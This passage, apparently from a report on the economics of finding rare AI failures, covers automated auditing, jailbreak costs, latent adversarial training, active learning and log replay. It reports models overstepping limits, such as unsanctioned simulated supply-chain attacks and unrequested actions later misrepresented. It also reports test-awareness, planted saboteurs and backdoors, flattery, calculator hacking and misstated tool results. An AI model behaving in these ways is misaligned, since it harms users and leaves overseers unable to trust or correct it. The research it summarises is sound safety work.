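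The instructions now number more than 170. *Inspect Petri*, the documentation from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that has taken over the program, says a full run takes a few hours and "a non-trivial API spend", but gives no figure. The cost per failure depends on how often the auditor succeeds. If a conversation cost $3 and one in 20 ended in a real failure, each failure would cost $60 to find, before the cost of review. If only one in 400 did, each would cost $1,200. Some conversations are wasted, and Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises users to drop or rerun those in which the auditor failed or got stuck in a loop.

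Auditors have found behaviour that few people would think to look for. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when the simulated user asked. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors in the same tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 rarely deceived users or helped with misuse, so the search found far fewer failures in them than in older models.

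A newer model does not always make failures harder to find, because it can fail in new ways, and those failures are easy to find at first. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used Petri to simulate cybersecurity exercises and see whether models would attack systems they had no permission to touch. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that would normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt.

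#### Unrealistic tests

Petri's scores do not measure how often models fail in real use. They depend on how many of the instructions could plausibly provoke each behaviour, a mix that Anthropic calls largely arbitrary. Many models can also detect that the invented situations are tests and may behave better in them than with real users, in which case the search finds fewer failures even though users would meet just as many.

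Anthropic tried to make the conversations more believable by rewriting the instructions and adding a classifier that rejects implausible moves by the auditor. On Claude models, the two measures together produced a median reduction of 47% in signs that the model had noticed the test. One drawback was that opportunities to misbehave came later and among more mundane material, so some models missed them and the search became less productive. Other clues can't be removed, because a test of how a model uses unusual authority has to give it that authority, even if doing so looks suspicious.

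In the third version of Petri, Anthropic added an option to run the target with the instructions and surrounding software it has in real deployments. This makes the tests less artificial, but the auditor still chooses the situations. In later work on automated alignment research, Anthropic still described tests like Petri as only proxies for real-world misbehaviour.

#### False alarms

Adversarial search also makes an automated judge's flags more reliable, because failures are more common in the search conversations than in ordinary traffic. Suppose the judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations. If 20% of the search conversations contain a real failure, 82% of the flags are correct. In ordinary traffic with one failure in 1,000 conversations, fewer than 2% are. This advantage shrinks as the model improves. When only 2% of the search conversations contain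 a failure, 27% of the flags are correct. At $20 per expert review, the review cost of each confirmed failure rises from $24 to $74.

Nobody has published figures of this kind for Petri. The closest evidence comes from its sister program, Bloom, which generates many conversations about one behaviour that the researcher specifies. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) compared several judge models' scores with human scores on 40 conversations. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores and agreed with people most consistently on the clearest cases. This correlation does not give a false-alarm rate, and the team had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying Opus 4.1's mistakes.

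They also planted ten odd behaviours in Claude models, one at a time, and checked whether Bloom could tell each altered model from the original. It could for nine. The original model displayed the tenth, self-promotion, about as often as the altered one. The choice of searcher made a large difference. For a model that became increasingly peppy as a conversation went on, one searcher found a gap of about six points out of ten between the altered and original versions, while GPT-5 found a gap of one. A search that finds little can therefore mean that the searcher is weak.

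Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had a person work with an auditing agent on five models. The pair identified all three that the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and raised no alarm about the two harmless ones. Two harmless models are too few to tell us much about false alarms, since a method that wrongly flagged 78% of harmless models would still clear both about 5% of the time. The team also hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

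### Hours, bounties and attack budgets

The cost of finding failures is best documented for safeguards against misuse, because attackers will search for failures whether or not the developer does. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards that works across a range of forbidden requests. For requests about biological misuse, that time rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two systems released six months apart. At $170 an hour, the rate recruiters offer some physicists, the cost rose from $28 to about $1,200.

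The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested by then. The roughly fortyfold increase in time, from 10 minutes to 7 hours, also reflects more than the effect of correcting models from their failures. The expert in the 10-minute case used a weakness that was already public, while the 7-hour case required a new one. Companies had also added separate monitoring systems, in addition to training their models on known attacks.

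Failures are harder to find only in the areas the developer has chosen to defend. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a 2025 talk, Davies of the same institute said that finding a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Greater capability does not by itself make a model harder to attack. Across the models in a public attack competition, UK AISI found that scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack.

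*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, instead estimates the price of an automated search. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and calculated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. The search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. An expert who adapts to what works could break those two models for less.

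Developers also pay bounties for such failures. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of their defences against biological misuse. A bounty can be much lower than the cost of the search, because the developer pays only the people who succeed. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran in February 2025, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours, and the company paid $55,000 to the four who got through every level, or about $15 per hour of searching. Paying for the same hours at $60 each would have cost $222,000.

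These times are for finding failure modes. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, they can produce another hundred failures with it almost effortlessly, and the developer may need only a few of them for a correction. The seven hours for a universal jailbreak is therefore not directly comparable to the 26 minutes for one injurious sentence, which is a single failure.

### How far search escapes the cost of rarity

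A theorem in *Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives the most favourable version of the case for search. It imagines an ideal adversary that looks at the current model and immediately supplies examples of its remaining errors, drawn from the ordinary distribution of inputs. A suitable learning method then brings the error rate down to ε, with a probability of at least two thirds, in a number of rounds proportional to

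d × (a power of log(1/ε)),

where d measures how flexible the class of possible models is. Learning from ordinary samples takes a number of examples that grows roughly as d/ε. Going from one error in 100 to one in 100,000 multiplies 1/ε by 1,000. It multiplies the logarithm by only 2.5, and the square of the logarithm by about six. If the adversary stops behaving ideally, the guarantee lapses.

The theorem counts rounds but not the adversary's effort, which is what doubled for the contractors. Unlike an ideal adversary, real searchers also get stuck on one kind of error and supply inputs that nobody would use.

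How much this matters depends on numbers that a developer can only guess. If a model has 1,000 equally common failure modes with a combined failure rate of one in 100,000, and the engineer from the start of this section can find 800 of them, fixing those 800 would reduce the failure rate by four fifths. Achieving the same reduction through ordinary sampling would take about 161 million trials, which would cost $1.6 million at one cent each, plus $32,000 for review.

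| Assumption about the search | Cost of finding the 800 modes |
|---|---|
| Every find costs $100 | $80,000 |
| Half of the finds are modes that no user would trigger | $160,000 |
| The price doubles after every 200 modes | $300,000 |
| The price doubles after every 100 modes | $2.55 million |

Search can get several times harder and still be the cheaper option, but not if the price per distinct failure mode doubles quickly enough. No published experiment has tracked that price long enough to show which row is closest to reality. The contractors' price doubled after about 6,400 human-written examples, but nobody knows how many failure modes those examples covered.

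In every row, the last 200 modes remain. They cause a fifth of the original failures, and the engineer could search for years without finding one. A Good–Turing estimate based on the engineer's finds would leave them out, because it would describe only the modes that the engineer can reach. A different searcher may reach some of them, as the researchers did when they attacked their own story filter. Otherwise the developer must again wait for them to turn up in ordinary use.

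### Training without a failing input

Latent adversarial training is an attempt to correct failures that no search has found. It disturbs the model's internal activity directly, so it does not need an input that causes the failure. A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. One training step goes as follows:

1. Run the model on an ordinary input x and record the activations h(x) at a chosen layer.
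2. Find a small change δ to those activations that makes the model as likely as possible to fail.
3. Adjust the model's weights so that it behaves correctly even with δ added.

In symbols, the training looks for the weights θ that minimise

average over x of [ max L(h(x) + δ; θ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ],

where L is high when the model fails and ε, here a size limit rather than an error rate, keeps the change small. For the coding assistant, δ might push the activations toward whatever state leads it to write the insecure comparison, even though nobody knows which request would put it in that state.

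Searching among activations is easier than searching among texts. Activations vary continuously, so the gradient gives the direction in which failure becomes more likely, whereas words are discrete, so a searcher has to try one replacement after another. If finding the perturbation δ takes ten small steps, each training step needs roughly eleven times the usual computation, whether the failure occurs once in 100 requests or once in 100 million.

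Casper, Schulze and colleagues tried the method on image classifiers and language models in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). It usually improved both resistance to new kinds of attack and performance on normal inputs, compared with ordinary adversarial training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used a version that targets a specified bad behaviour in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). It helped to remove backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has planted in a model to appear only after a secret trigger. The training did not use the trigger, and random sampling would almost never find such a failure.

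The developer still has to say what counts as a failure, because step 2 needs something to maximise. The disturbed activations may also be ones that no input could produce, in which case the developer is training against failures that could never happen. If ε is too small, the disturbance may not reach the dangerous states, and if ε is too large, the training can damage normal behaviour.

The method also gives the developer no confirmed failures to retest, and showing that the failure rate has fallen still takes as many ordinary trials as after any other correction.

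## Active learning when failures are rare

Importance sampling and adversarial search make failures more common among the trials. Active learning instead leaves the trials as they are and reduces the number of outputs people have to check. A program chooses which unlabelled outputs a person should check, the person labels each one as a failure or not, and the program uses the new labels to make better choices next time.

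Suppose the coding assistant has produced a million outputs, and 100 of them are failures. An expert who labels 1,000 at random will find 0.1 failures on average. Suppose also that a detector, a program that estimates how likely each output is to be a failure, ranks all the outputs, and that its top 1% contains 60 of the 100 failures. An expert who labels 1,000 random outputs from that top 1% will find six on average. Active learning therefore reduces the number of labels needed to find each failure by a factor of 60, but it doesn't reduce the number of outputs the developer has to produce.

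At the earlier prices of $20 for an expert review and one cent for running and screening a trial, one failure costs:

| Outputs that the expert labels | Labels per failure | Cost of labels | Cost of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 10,000 | $200,000 | $100 |
| All of the detector's top 1% | 167 | $3,333 | $167 |
| Only real failures (a perfect detector) | 1 | $20 | $100 |

If the failure rate drops to one in 100,000, a perfect detector still needs only one label per failure, but the trials now cost $1,000. No method of choosing which outputs to label can reduce the cost of the trials. Active learning is therefore most useful when experts are expensive and the outputs already exist, for instance because users asked for them.

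### Three ways to choose

The labels usually train the detector, but they can also train the AI model itself. For example, *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) makes choosing which examples to label part of reinforcement learning.

The most common method is uncertainty sampling:

1. A person labels a small random sample of outputs.
2. The developer trains a detector on those labels.
3. The detector gives every unlabelled output a probability of being a failure, and the program picks the output closest to 50%.
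4. The person labels it, and the developer retrains the detector.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the budget runs out.

If the detector gives an output a 0.1% chance of being a failure, labeling it will almost certainly confirm that it is fine and improve the detector very little. When failures are rare, few outputs get a probability above 50%, so the most uncertain outputs are mostly the ones with the highest probabilities. Programs often select units larger than a single output. *FailureSpot* (2026), which detects the moments when robots fail, ranks whole recordings by uncertainty because people find it easier to label a complete recording than isolated moments.

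In query by committee, the developer trains several detectors, has each one vote on every output, and sends the outputs with the most divided votes to a person to label. With five detectors, a three-to-two split comes before a four-to-one split. Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, tested a version designed for rare classes. It gives extra weight to votes for the rare class, then selects a batch of the most disputed examples with equal expected numbers of each class.

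Similarity search starts from known failures:

1. A program converts every output into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar outputs get similar lists.
2. It finds the nearest neighbours of the examples that people have labelled so far.
3. It chooses among those neighbours, by uncertainty or some other rule, and a person labels the chosen ones.
4. The neighbours of the newly labelled examples join the candidates, and the program chooses again.

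*Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (Coleman et al., 2020) developed this method for image collections too large to scan in every round, including one of 10 billion images. The method found rare concepts about as well as methods that scan everything, with up to a thousand times less computation. It did better on concepts whose examples lie close together, such as "monster truck" and "blackberry", than on those whose examples are scattered, such as "electric blue" and "meal". It would probably also do better on insecure comparisons of secret tokens, which are likely to resemble one another, than on insecure code in general, which is more varied.

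### When uncertainty sampling saves the most

Some studies have found that uncertainty sampling reduces the number of labels needed fivefold, while others have found that it does worse than random choice. *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) attributes much of this variation to the error rate of the finished classifier. The method saves more labels when that error rate is lower.

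Their argument concerns logistic regression, a simple type of classifier. If the classifier gives an output a failure probability of σ, the information in its label is proportional to

σ(1 − σ).

This is 1/4 for an output at 50% and about 1/1,000 for one at 0.1%. For a randomly chosen output, the chance that the classifier is wrong is the smaller of σ and 1 − σ, provided its probabilities are accurate. The larger of the two is always between 1/2 and 1. Their product therefore averages somewhere between half the error rate and the full error rate. Dividing 1/4 by these two limits gives

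1/(4 × error) < saving < 1/(2 × error),

where the saving is the number of random labels that one well-chosen label replaces. If the finished classifier is wrong 25% of the time, the saving is at most twofold. At 5% it is between fivefold and tenfold, and at 1% between 25-fold and 50-fold. The formula describes the limit of very many labels and also assumes that the data are fairly symmetrical around the boundary between the two classes.

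Mussmann and Liang also tested uncertainty sampling on 21 public datasets, starting each run with 100 random labels and stopping at 1,000. Whenever the final error was below 10%, uncertainty sampling needed at most a third as many labels as random sampling.

*TRACE* (2026) reports a much smaller saving in labels on a harder task, in which classifiers used records of AI agents' work to identify where and how the agents had gone wrong. The classifiers' accuracy levelled off at about 0.66 out of 1. Getting close to that level took 300 labels with uncertainty sampling and 400 with random sampling.

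### The cold start

Attenberg and Provost worked on a system to keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech, pornography and similar content. Depending on the category, between one page in 10,000 and one in 10 million was objectionable. They tried several methods on six collections of text in which the rare class was more common, making up between about one example in 20 and one in 200. Uncertainty sampling nearly always beat random sampling.

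They then removed more and more of the rare pages from one collection. When only one page in 10,000 belonged to the rare class, neither method could reliably find even one rare page with 10,000 labels. This is the cold-start problem. Uncertainty sampling needs a detector that can roughly tell failures from other outputs, and the developer cannot train one without examples of failures.

Attenberg and Provost's result, which describes how hard it is to get a working detector, is compatible with Mussmann and Liang's, which describes how quickly uncertainty sampling refines one. Mussmann and Liang's formula applies only once the classifier has roughly found the boundary between the two classes, and a low error rate doesn't show this when failures are rare. If one output in 10,000 is a failure, a detector that passes everything is wrong only 0.01% of the time. The formula would then predict that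 uncertainty sampling needs 2,500 to 5,000 times fewer labels than random sampling, although the detector has learned nothing. Mussmann and Liang left out 11 datasets on which the classifier was less than one percentage point better than always guessing the more common class. They also began with 100 random labels, which would have only a 1% chance of including a failure this rare.

Knowing one failure can greatly reduce the number of labels a tester needs. Suppose the coding assistant fails only on files whose length falls in a range covering one ten-thousandth of all possible lengths. A tester with no known failure may have to try 10,000 lengths to find the range. If somebody supplies one failure, the tester can search for each edge of the range by repeatedly halving the interval that must contain it. About 17 labels locate an edge to within a tenth of the range's width, so about 34 are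 enough for both.

#### Asking people to search

Attenberg and Provost's solution was to ask people to search for examples of the rare class, for instance with a search engine. If one page in 1,000 is objectionable, finding 30 by labelling random pages takes about 30,000 labels. When they paid online workers to find several hundred objectionable pages, each page cost about twice as much as a label, so 30 would cost about as much as 60 labels. In their experiment on newsgroup articles, searching was the better use of money until one search cost about eight times as much as one label.

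They also tested a combination that starts with searching and switches to uncertainty sampling when further searching brings little improvement for its cost. On the newsgroup articles, at the price where searching and uncertainty sampling were equally good, the combination did better than either.

These experiments probably make human searchers look more effective than they are, because Attenberg and Provost simulated the search by drawing random examples from each class. Real searchers tend to find the obvious examples first and take longer to find the rest. Attenberg and Provost acknowledge this and suggest steering people away from the kinds of example that the detector already recognises.

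The coding assistant's developer would use adversarial search to find examples of the insecure comparison. At $100 per failure, 30 examples would cost $3,000. The developer could then train a detector on them and use it to rank ordinary outputs.

#### Starting from a description

A language model can act as a detector before anyone has labelled a single example, because the developer can describe the failure in a prompt. Google Research (2025) used this approach to find clickbait among advertisements, where less than 1% of live traffic was clickbait. joejoe1313 (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, summarises the procedure:

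1. A language model labels a large pool of advertisements from a written description.
2. A program groups similar advertisements together and finds places where the two labels overlap.
3. Experts label advertisements from those confusing places.
4. The team retrains the model on the experts' labels and repeats the process until the model's agreement with the experts stops improving.

Five or six rounds took about 250 to 450 expert labels in total. A random sample of that size would probably have contained fewer than five clickbait advertisements. The comparison models learned from about 100,000 labels by crowd workers. The new procedure raised a 3.25-billion-parameter model's agreement with experts by 55–65%, measured by Cohen's kappa. This measure corrects for chance agreement.

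The reduction in this experiment was between 220-fold and 400-fold. The 10,000-fold figure in the title is the largest reduction that Google reports from its production systems. The experiment both replaced crowd workers with experts and had the program choose the advertisements, so some of the improvement may come from better labels. The comparison cannot show how much.

### Choosing which inputs to run

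Active learning can save trials as well as labels if the program can predict failures from the inputs alone, because it can then choose which inputs to run. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, uses other models' past results and the similarity between questions to predict which questions a model will get wrong. Among the questions the model will probably get wrong, it picks the one whose result is most uncertain, runs the model on it and updates its predictions. Other models' results help with the cold start because models often fail on the same questions.

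On StrategyQA, a test of general reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 48% of the questions picked this way, compared with 17.3% of random ones. On a test of school mathematics, it failed on 30% of the picked questions and 7% of random ones. The failures found this way were more alike than those from random questions. To get more variety, Huang and colleagues had a language model write new questions modelled on likely failures while moving from topic to topic. Between 21% and 33% of these produced failures. In mathematics, only 7% of questions written without guidance produced failures. In general reasoning, 30% did, which was about the same as for guided questions, but the unguided questions were more repetitive.

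In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) studied prompts that sometimes lead to unsafe answers. They ran 5,694 prompts five times each on two small models, then trained a program on the results to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail in another 150 runs.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were unsafe | 7.5% | 0.63% |
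| Prompts that failed within five runs | 771 | 84 |
| Other prompts that failed within 150 more runs | 790 | 214 |
| Of these, the number in the program's top 10% | 201 | 40 |
| Runs per newly found prompt, testing all remaining prompts | 935 | 3,932 |
| Runs per newly found prompt, testing only the top 10% | 368 | 2,104 |

The ranking improved the yield per run by a factor of 2.5 for Qwen and 1.9 for Gemma. The smaller gain for Gemma may be due to a milder form of the cold start, since the program had only 84 failing prompts to learn from, compared with 771 for Qwen. Simply ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures worked nearly as well, improving the yield by a factor of 2.4 for Qwen and 1.7 for Gemma.

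An automated judge flagged answers as unsafe. One of the researchers checked 200 answers and found that about a fifth of the judge's flags were wrong. A single wrong flag in 150 runs makes a safe prompt count as failing, so some of the newly found prompts may be false alarms.

The rarest failures in these two studies occurred in 0.63% of answers, which is still hundreds of times more common than one in 100,000. If the gains shrink as known failures become scarcer, they will be smallest for the models that are most expensive to correct.

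### Confident failures

Uncertainty sampling does not send a person the outputs that the detector is confident about, so it misses confident failures, which are failures that the detector rates as almost certainly fine. Suppose all the known insecure comparisons involve a variable called "token". The detector may learn to rely on that word and give a very low score to an equally insecure comparison of a variable called "sig". No one labels that output, so training never corrects the error.

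Attenberg and Provost saw something similar with the newsgroup articles. Uncertainty sampling improved the detector quickly at first, then barely improved it for a long time. The rare class covered several subjects, and the detector confidently assigned some of its articles to the common class. Uncertainty sampling selected those articles only after it had gone through many that the detector was less certain about. The committee method often had the same problem, because its detectors all misclassified the same articles. Similarity search can also miss such examples if they don't resemble any known failure.

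Checking random outputs can catch failures that the detector misses, but it is expensive. In the first example of this section, 40 of the 100 failures are among the 990,000 outputs outside the detector's top 1%. An expert who labels 1,000 of these outputs at random will find 0.04 failures on average. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the expert would have to label about 74,000, at a cost of $1.5 million.

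Using the AI model's own uncertainty does not solve this. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. This can expose guesses, but semantic entropy is zero when a model makes the same mistake every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's repeated errors on 35 × 43 are roughly of this kind, since a majority vote over 16 answers did not remove them.

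### Failure rates from chosen labels

If the expert labels 1,000 outputs from the detector's top 1% and finds six failures, the failure rate among the labelled outputs is 0.6%, but the real rate is 0.01%. Importance weights cannot correct this, because a program that always picks the highest-scoring outputs has no chance of choosing the 40 failures outside the top 1%.

Active testing chooses which examples to label in order to measure a model's performance. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* describes one such method, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Huang and colleagues' program can estimate a model's failure rate to within one percentage point with 8 to 65 times fewer samples than the alternatives they tried. That margin is useful for a model that fails on 10% of questions, but it can't distinguish a failure rate of one in 100,000 from one in 200.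 The program's estimates also depend on choosing suitable models for comparison, and including results from unrelated models made the error up to 100 times larger.

Examples chosen for labeling with one model can also be less useful for training the next. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell and colleagues (2019) found that new models trained on examples chosen with an older model did not consistently do better than those trained on random examples. In a correction loop, the developer changes the model with every release, so the labeled examples may lose some of their advantage over random ones after a few rounds.

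Attenberg and Provost warn that if a developer uses the same filter to choose examples for labeling and to build the test set, the test will contain only the kinds of failure that the filter can find. Suppose the developer of the coding assistant corrects all 60 failures in the detector's top 1%, then uses the same detector to look for failures in a million new outputs. The experts may find none, even though the assistant still fails 40 times in a million.

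## Deployment logs as a source of failures

Once a model is in use, people run it millions of times on the very inputs the developer cares about, at no extra cost to the correction loop. A month of logs contains

failures = p × number of trials.

At 10 million requests a month, the coding assistant's logs contain 100,000 failures when 1% of requests fail, and 100 when one in 100,000 fails. If traffic doubles whenever the failure rate halves, the number of failures each month stays the same.

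Steadily growing traffic tends to produce this balance by itself. Suppose each halving takes k failures and the developer finds every failure in the logs. When failures are plentiful, the failure rate falls faster than traffic grows, so the supply shrinks. When they are scarce, traffic grows faster than the model improves, and the supply recovers. It settles at the point where one halving takes as long as one doubling of traffic. If traffic doubles every D months, that supply is

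k/D failures per month.

If halving the failure rate takes 200 failures and traffic doubles every year, the logs eventually supply about 17 failures a month, and the failure rate halves once a year. The number of users who run into a failure each month then stops falling, even though the model keeps improving.

Traffic rarely keeps doubling at a steady pace for long. Waymo's cumulative driverless mileage more than doubled in nine months, from 127 million miles in September 2025 (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025) to 271.3 million in June 2026. But the monthly supply of failures depends on new miles, which grew much more slowly. The fleet drove about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, only a tenth more than its quarterly average over the previous two quarters. By Teslarati's figures, annual mileage on Tesla's Full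 Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that a human driver has to watch, grew 3.4-fold in 2024, to 2.25 billion miles, and 1.9-fold in 2025. If the system's failure rate had halved each year, its supply of failures would have grown by 70% in 2024 and shrunk slightly in 2025.

### Finding the failures

Someone still has to find the failures among all the successful runs. Let r be a detector's recall, the share of real failures that it flags, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Each trial has a probability of p·r of producing a correct flag and f(1 − p) of producing a false one. A confirmed failure therefore takes 1/(p·r) trials and

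1 + f(1 − p)/(p·r)

expert reviews. The table uses a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. It keeps the earlier price of $20 per review and assumes that screening accounts for half of the earlier cent per trial, since the user's request now covers the other half.

| Failure rate | Trials per confirmed failure | Reviews per confirmed failure | Price, before any harm |
|---|---|---|---|
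| 1% | 111 | 1.1 | $23 |
| 0.1% | 1,111 | 2.1 | $48 |
| 0.01% | 11,111 | 12 | $298 |
| 0.001% | 111,111 | 112 | $2,798 |

The earlier estimate for the last row was only $1,040, including the cost of running the model, because it assumed that half of all flags are correct. If the false-alarm rate is fixed instead, expert review is again the largest cost. In a month of 10 million requests, the detector catches 90 of the 100 failures and raises 10,000 false alarms. Reviewing those false alarms at 20 minutes each would take about 20 engineers working full time.

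To keep half the flags correct, the developer has to reduce the false-alarm rate in proportion to the failure rate, to about one in 111,000 in this case. A second grading model can achieve much of this reduction. If it checks only flagged outputs, passes on 90% of real failures and dismisses 99% of false alarms, a confirmed failure takes 2.2 reviews instead of 112 and costs about $660. This assumes that the two graders make independent mistakes, but when one language model wrongly flags an ordinary comparison, another will often flag it too. The experts can also start with the flags most likely to be real failures, as in active learning.

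#### When experts disagree

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes this problem in mental health. It estimates that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% contained signs of suicidal thoughts, and 0.03% suggested an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. With a detector as good as the one in the table, reviewers would have to read 12 messages to find each one with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Bad replies are rarer still, because most sensitive messages presumably get an acceptable answer. If one in ten replies to messages with signs of psychosis or mania were bad, the failure rate would be one in 100,000 messages. OpenAI compares its detectors to tests for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

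Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the model's responses to serious mental health situations. They agreed with each other on whether a response was acceptable only 71–77% of the time. If two experts each judge a response correctly with probability a, independently of one another, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

Agreement of 74% therefore corresponds to an accuracy of about 85%. That accuracy would be tolerable if most flags were correct, but at a failure rate of one in 100,000, experts see 111 false alarms for every real failure. Wrongly confirming 15% of these would add about 17 harmless responses to the training set for each real failure. A majority vote of three experts would reduce this to about seven, at three times the cost. These figures probably overstate the errors, because actual false alarms are likely to be easier to judge than the difficult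 cases the clinicians reviewed. But some of the disagreement may come from questions with no single right answer, which more reviewers would not settle.

OpenAI reports that the update reduced undesired responses in real mental health conversations by an estimated 65%. On a test of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, the share of undesired responses fell from 73% to 8%, an 89% reduction. The company needs such tests because real cases are so rare that small changes in how it counts them can noticeably change the result.

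### What users report

Users can also flag failures, for instance by clicking a thumbs-down button. Suppose they flag 5% of failures and 0.5% of good answers. If 1% of answers are failures, an expert who reads only the flagged answers reviews about 11 for each failure found. If one answer in 100,000 is a failure, the expert reviews about 10,000. At that lower rate, reading only the answers flagged by both a user and the automated detector reduces this to 12, if the two flags are independent, but misses more than 95% of the failures.

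These figures assume that users can recognise a failure. The insecure comparison of secret tokens works correctly in ordinary use, and a programmer who knew why it was dangerous would probably have asked for the safe function, so users report almost none of these failures.

Users may prefer the failure. They give better ratings to answers that seem to agree with them, as *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* points out, so a model trained on ratings can learn to be enthusiastic and agreeable. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulsive plans, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company concluded that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward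 signal, which had been limiting flattery.

If a developer uses ratings from users only to choose which answers an expert should read, the expert will waste some time on false alarms. Using the ratings directly as a reward also trains the model on every mistake the users make.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

When a developer finds a failure in the logs, a user has already encountered it. Deployment simulation, the OpenAI method from the first section, can find failures earlier by having an unreleased model answer messages from old conversations. The study by Williams and colleagues used conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful and sexual content, invented facts, and false claims to have finished a task.

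#### How good the forecasts were

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 92% of large changes, compared with 54% for adversarially selected prompts. The median error in its forecasts of rates was a factor of 1.5. In one of its best forecasts, it predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate what its tools had done 198 times per 100,000 turns. The actual rate was 207, up from 65 with GPT-5.2.

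However, the simulation did not predict GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation was closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Developers cannot use the simulation only for large changes, because they do not know beforehand which changes will be large.

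The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, which occurred at 21 times the predicted rate. Assuming no change would have been off by a factor of only about three. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the real software environment, their largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold, so better engineering may remove most of the problem. Their automated audit would also have detected calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

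#### The smallest rate it can detect

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. New kinds of misbehaviour had to be more common for the study to detect them reliably, at about one in 35,000. The researchers assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000. At a rate of one in 35,000, it would appear 20 times on average, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

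For much rarer failures, such as those in one in ten million conversations, Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling, which means oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling. A developer could also extrapolate from near misses. But neither method would help if a new model's abilities create risks that the old conversations do not bring out.

#### Comparing versions fairly

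Replaying conversations also helps to show whether a correction worked. For most kinds of misbehaviour, rates varied from week to week within a single release, often by more than they changed when a new model replaced the old one. Some of this variation came from changes to the system's instructions and other adjustments after release, and some may have come from changes in what users asked. A drop in logged failures after a correction may therefore have another cause. If the original and corrected models answer the same messages, differences in traffic can't affect the comparison.

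Replayed conversations are also hard for models to recognize as tests, unlike the invented situations in Petri. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It labeled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each type of traditional test as tests.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other things that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, the researchers therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. A judge model then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. At first, it wrongly chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50%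 expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

#### What outsiders can do

Only the developer has the private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had three GPT-5 models answer messages from 100,000 of these conversations. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Using these estimates to pick which of two models would misbehave less was right in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

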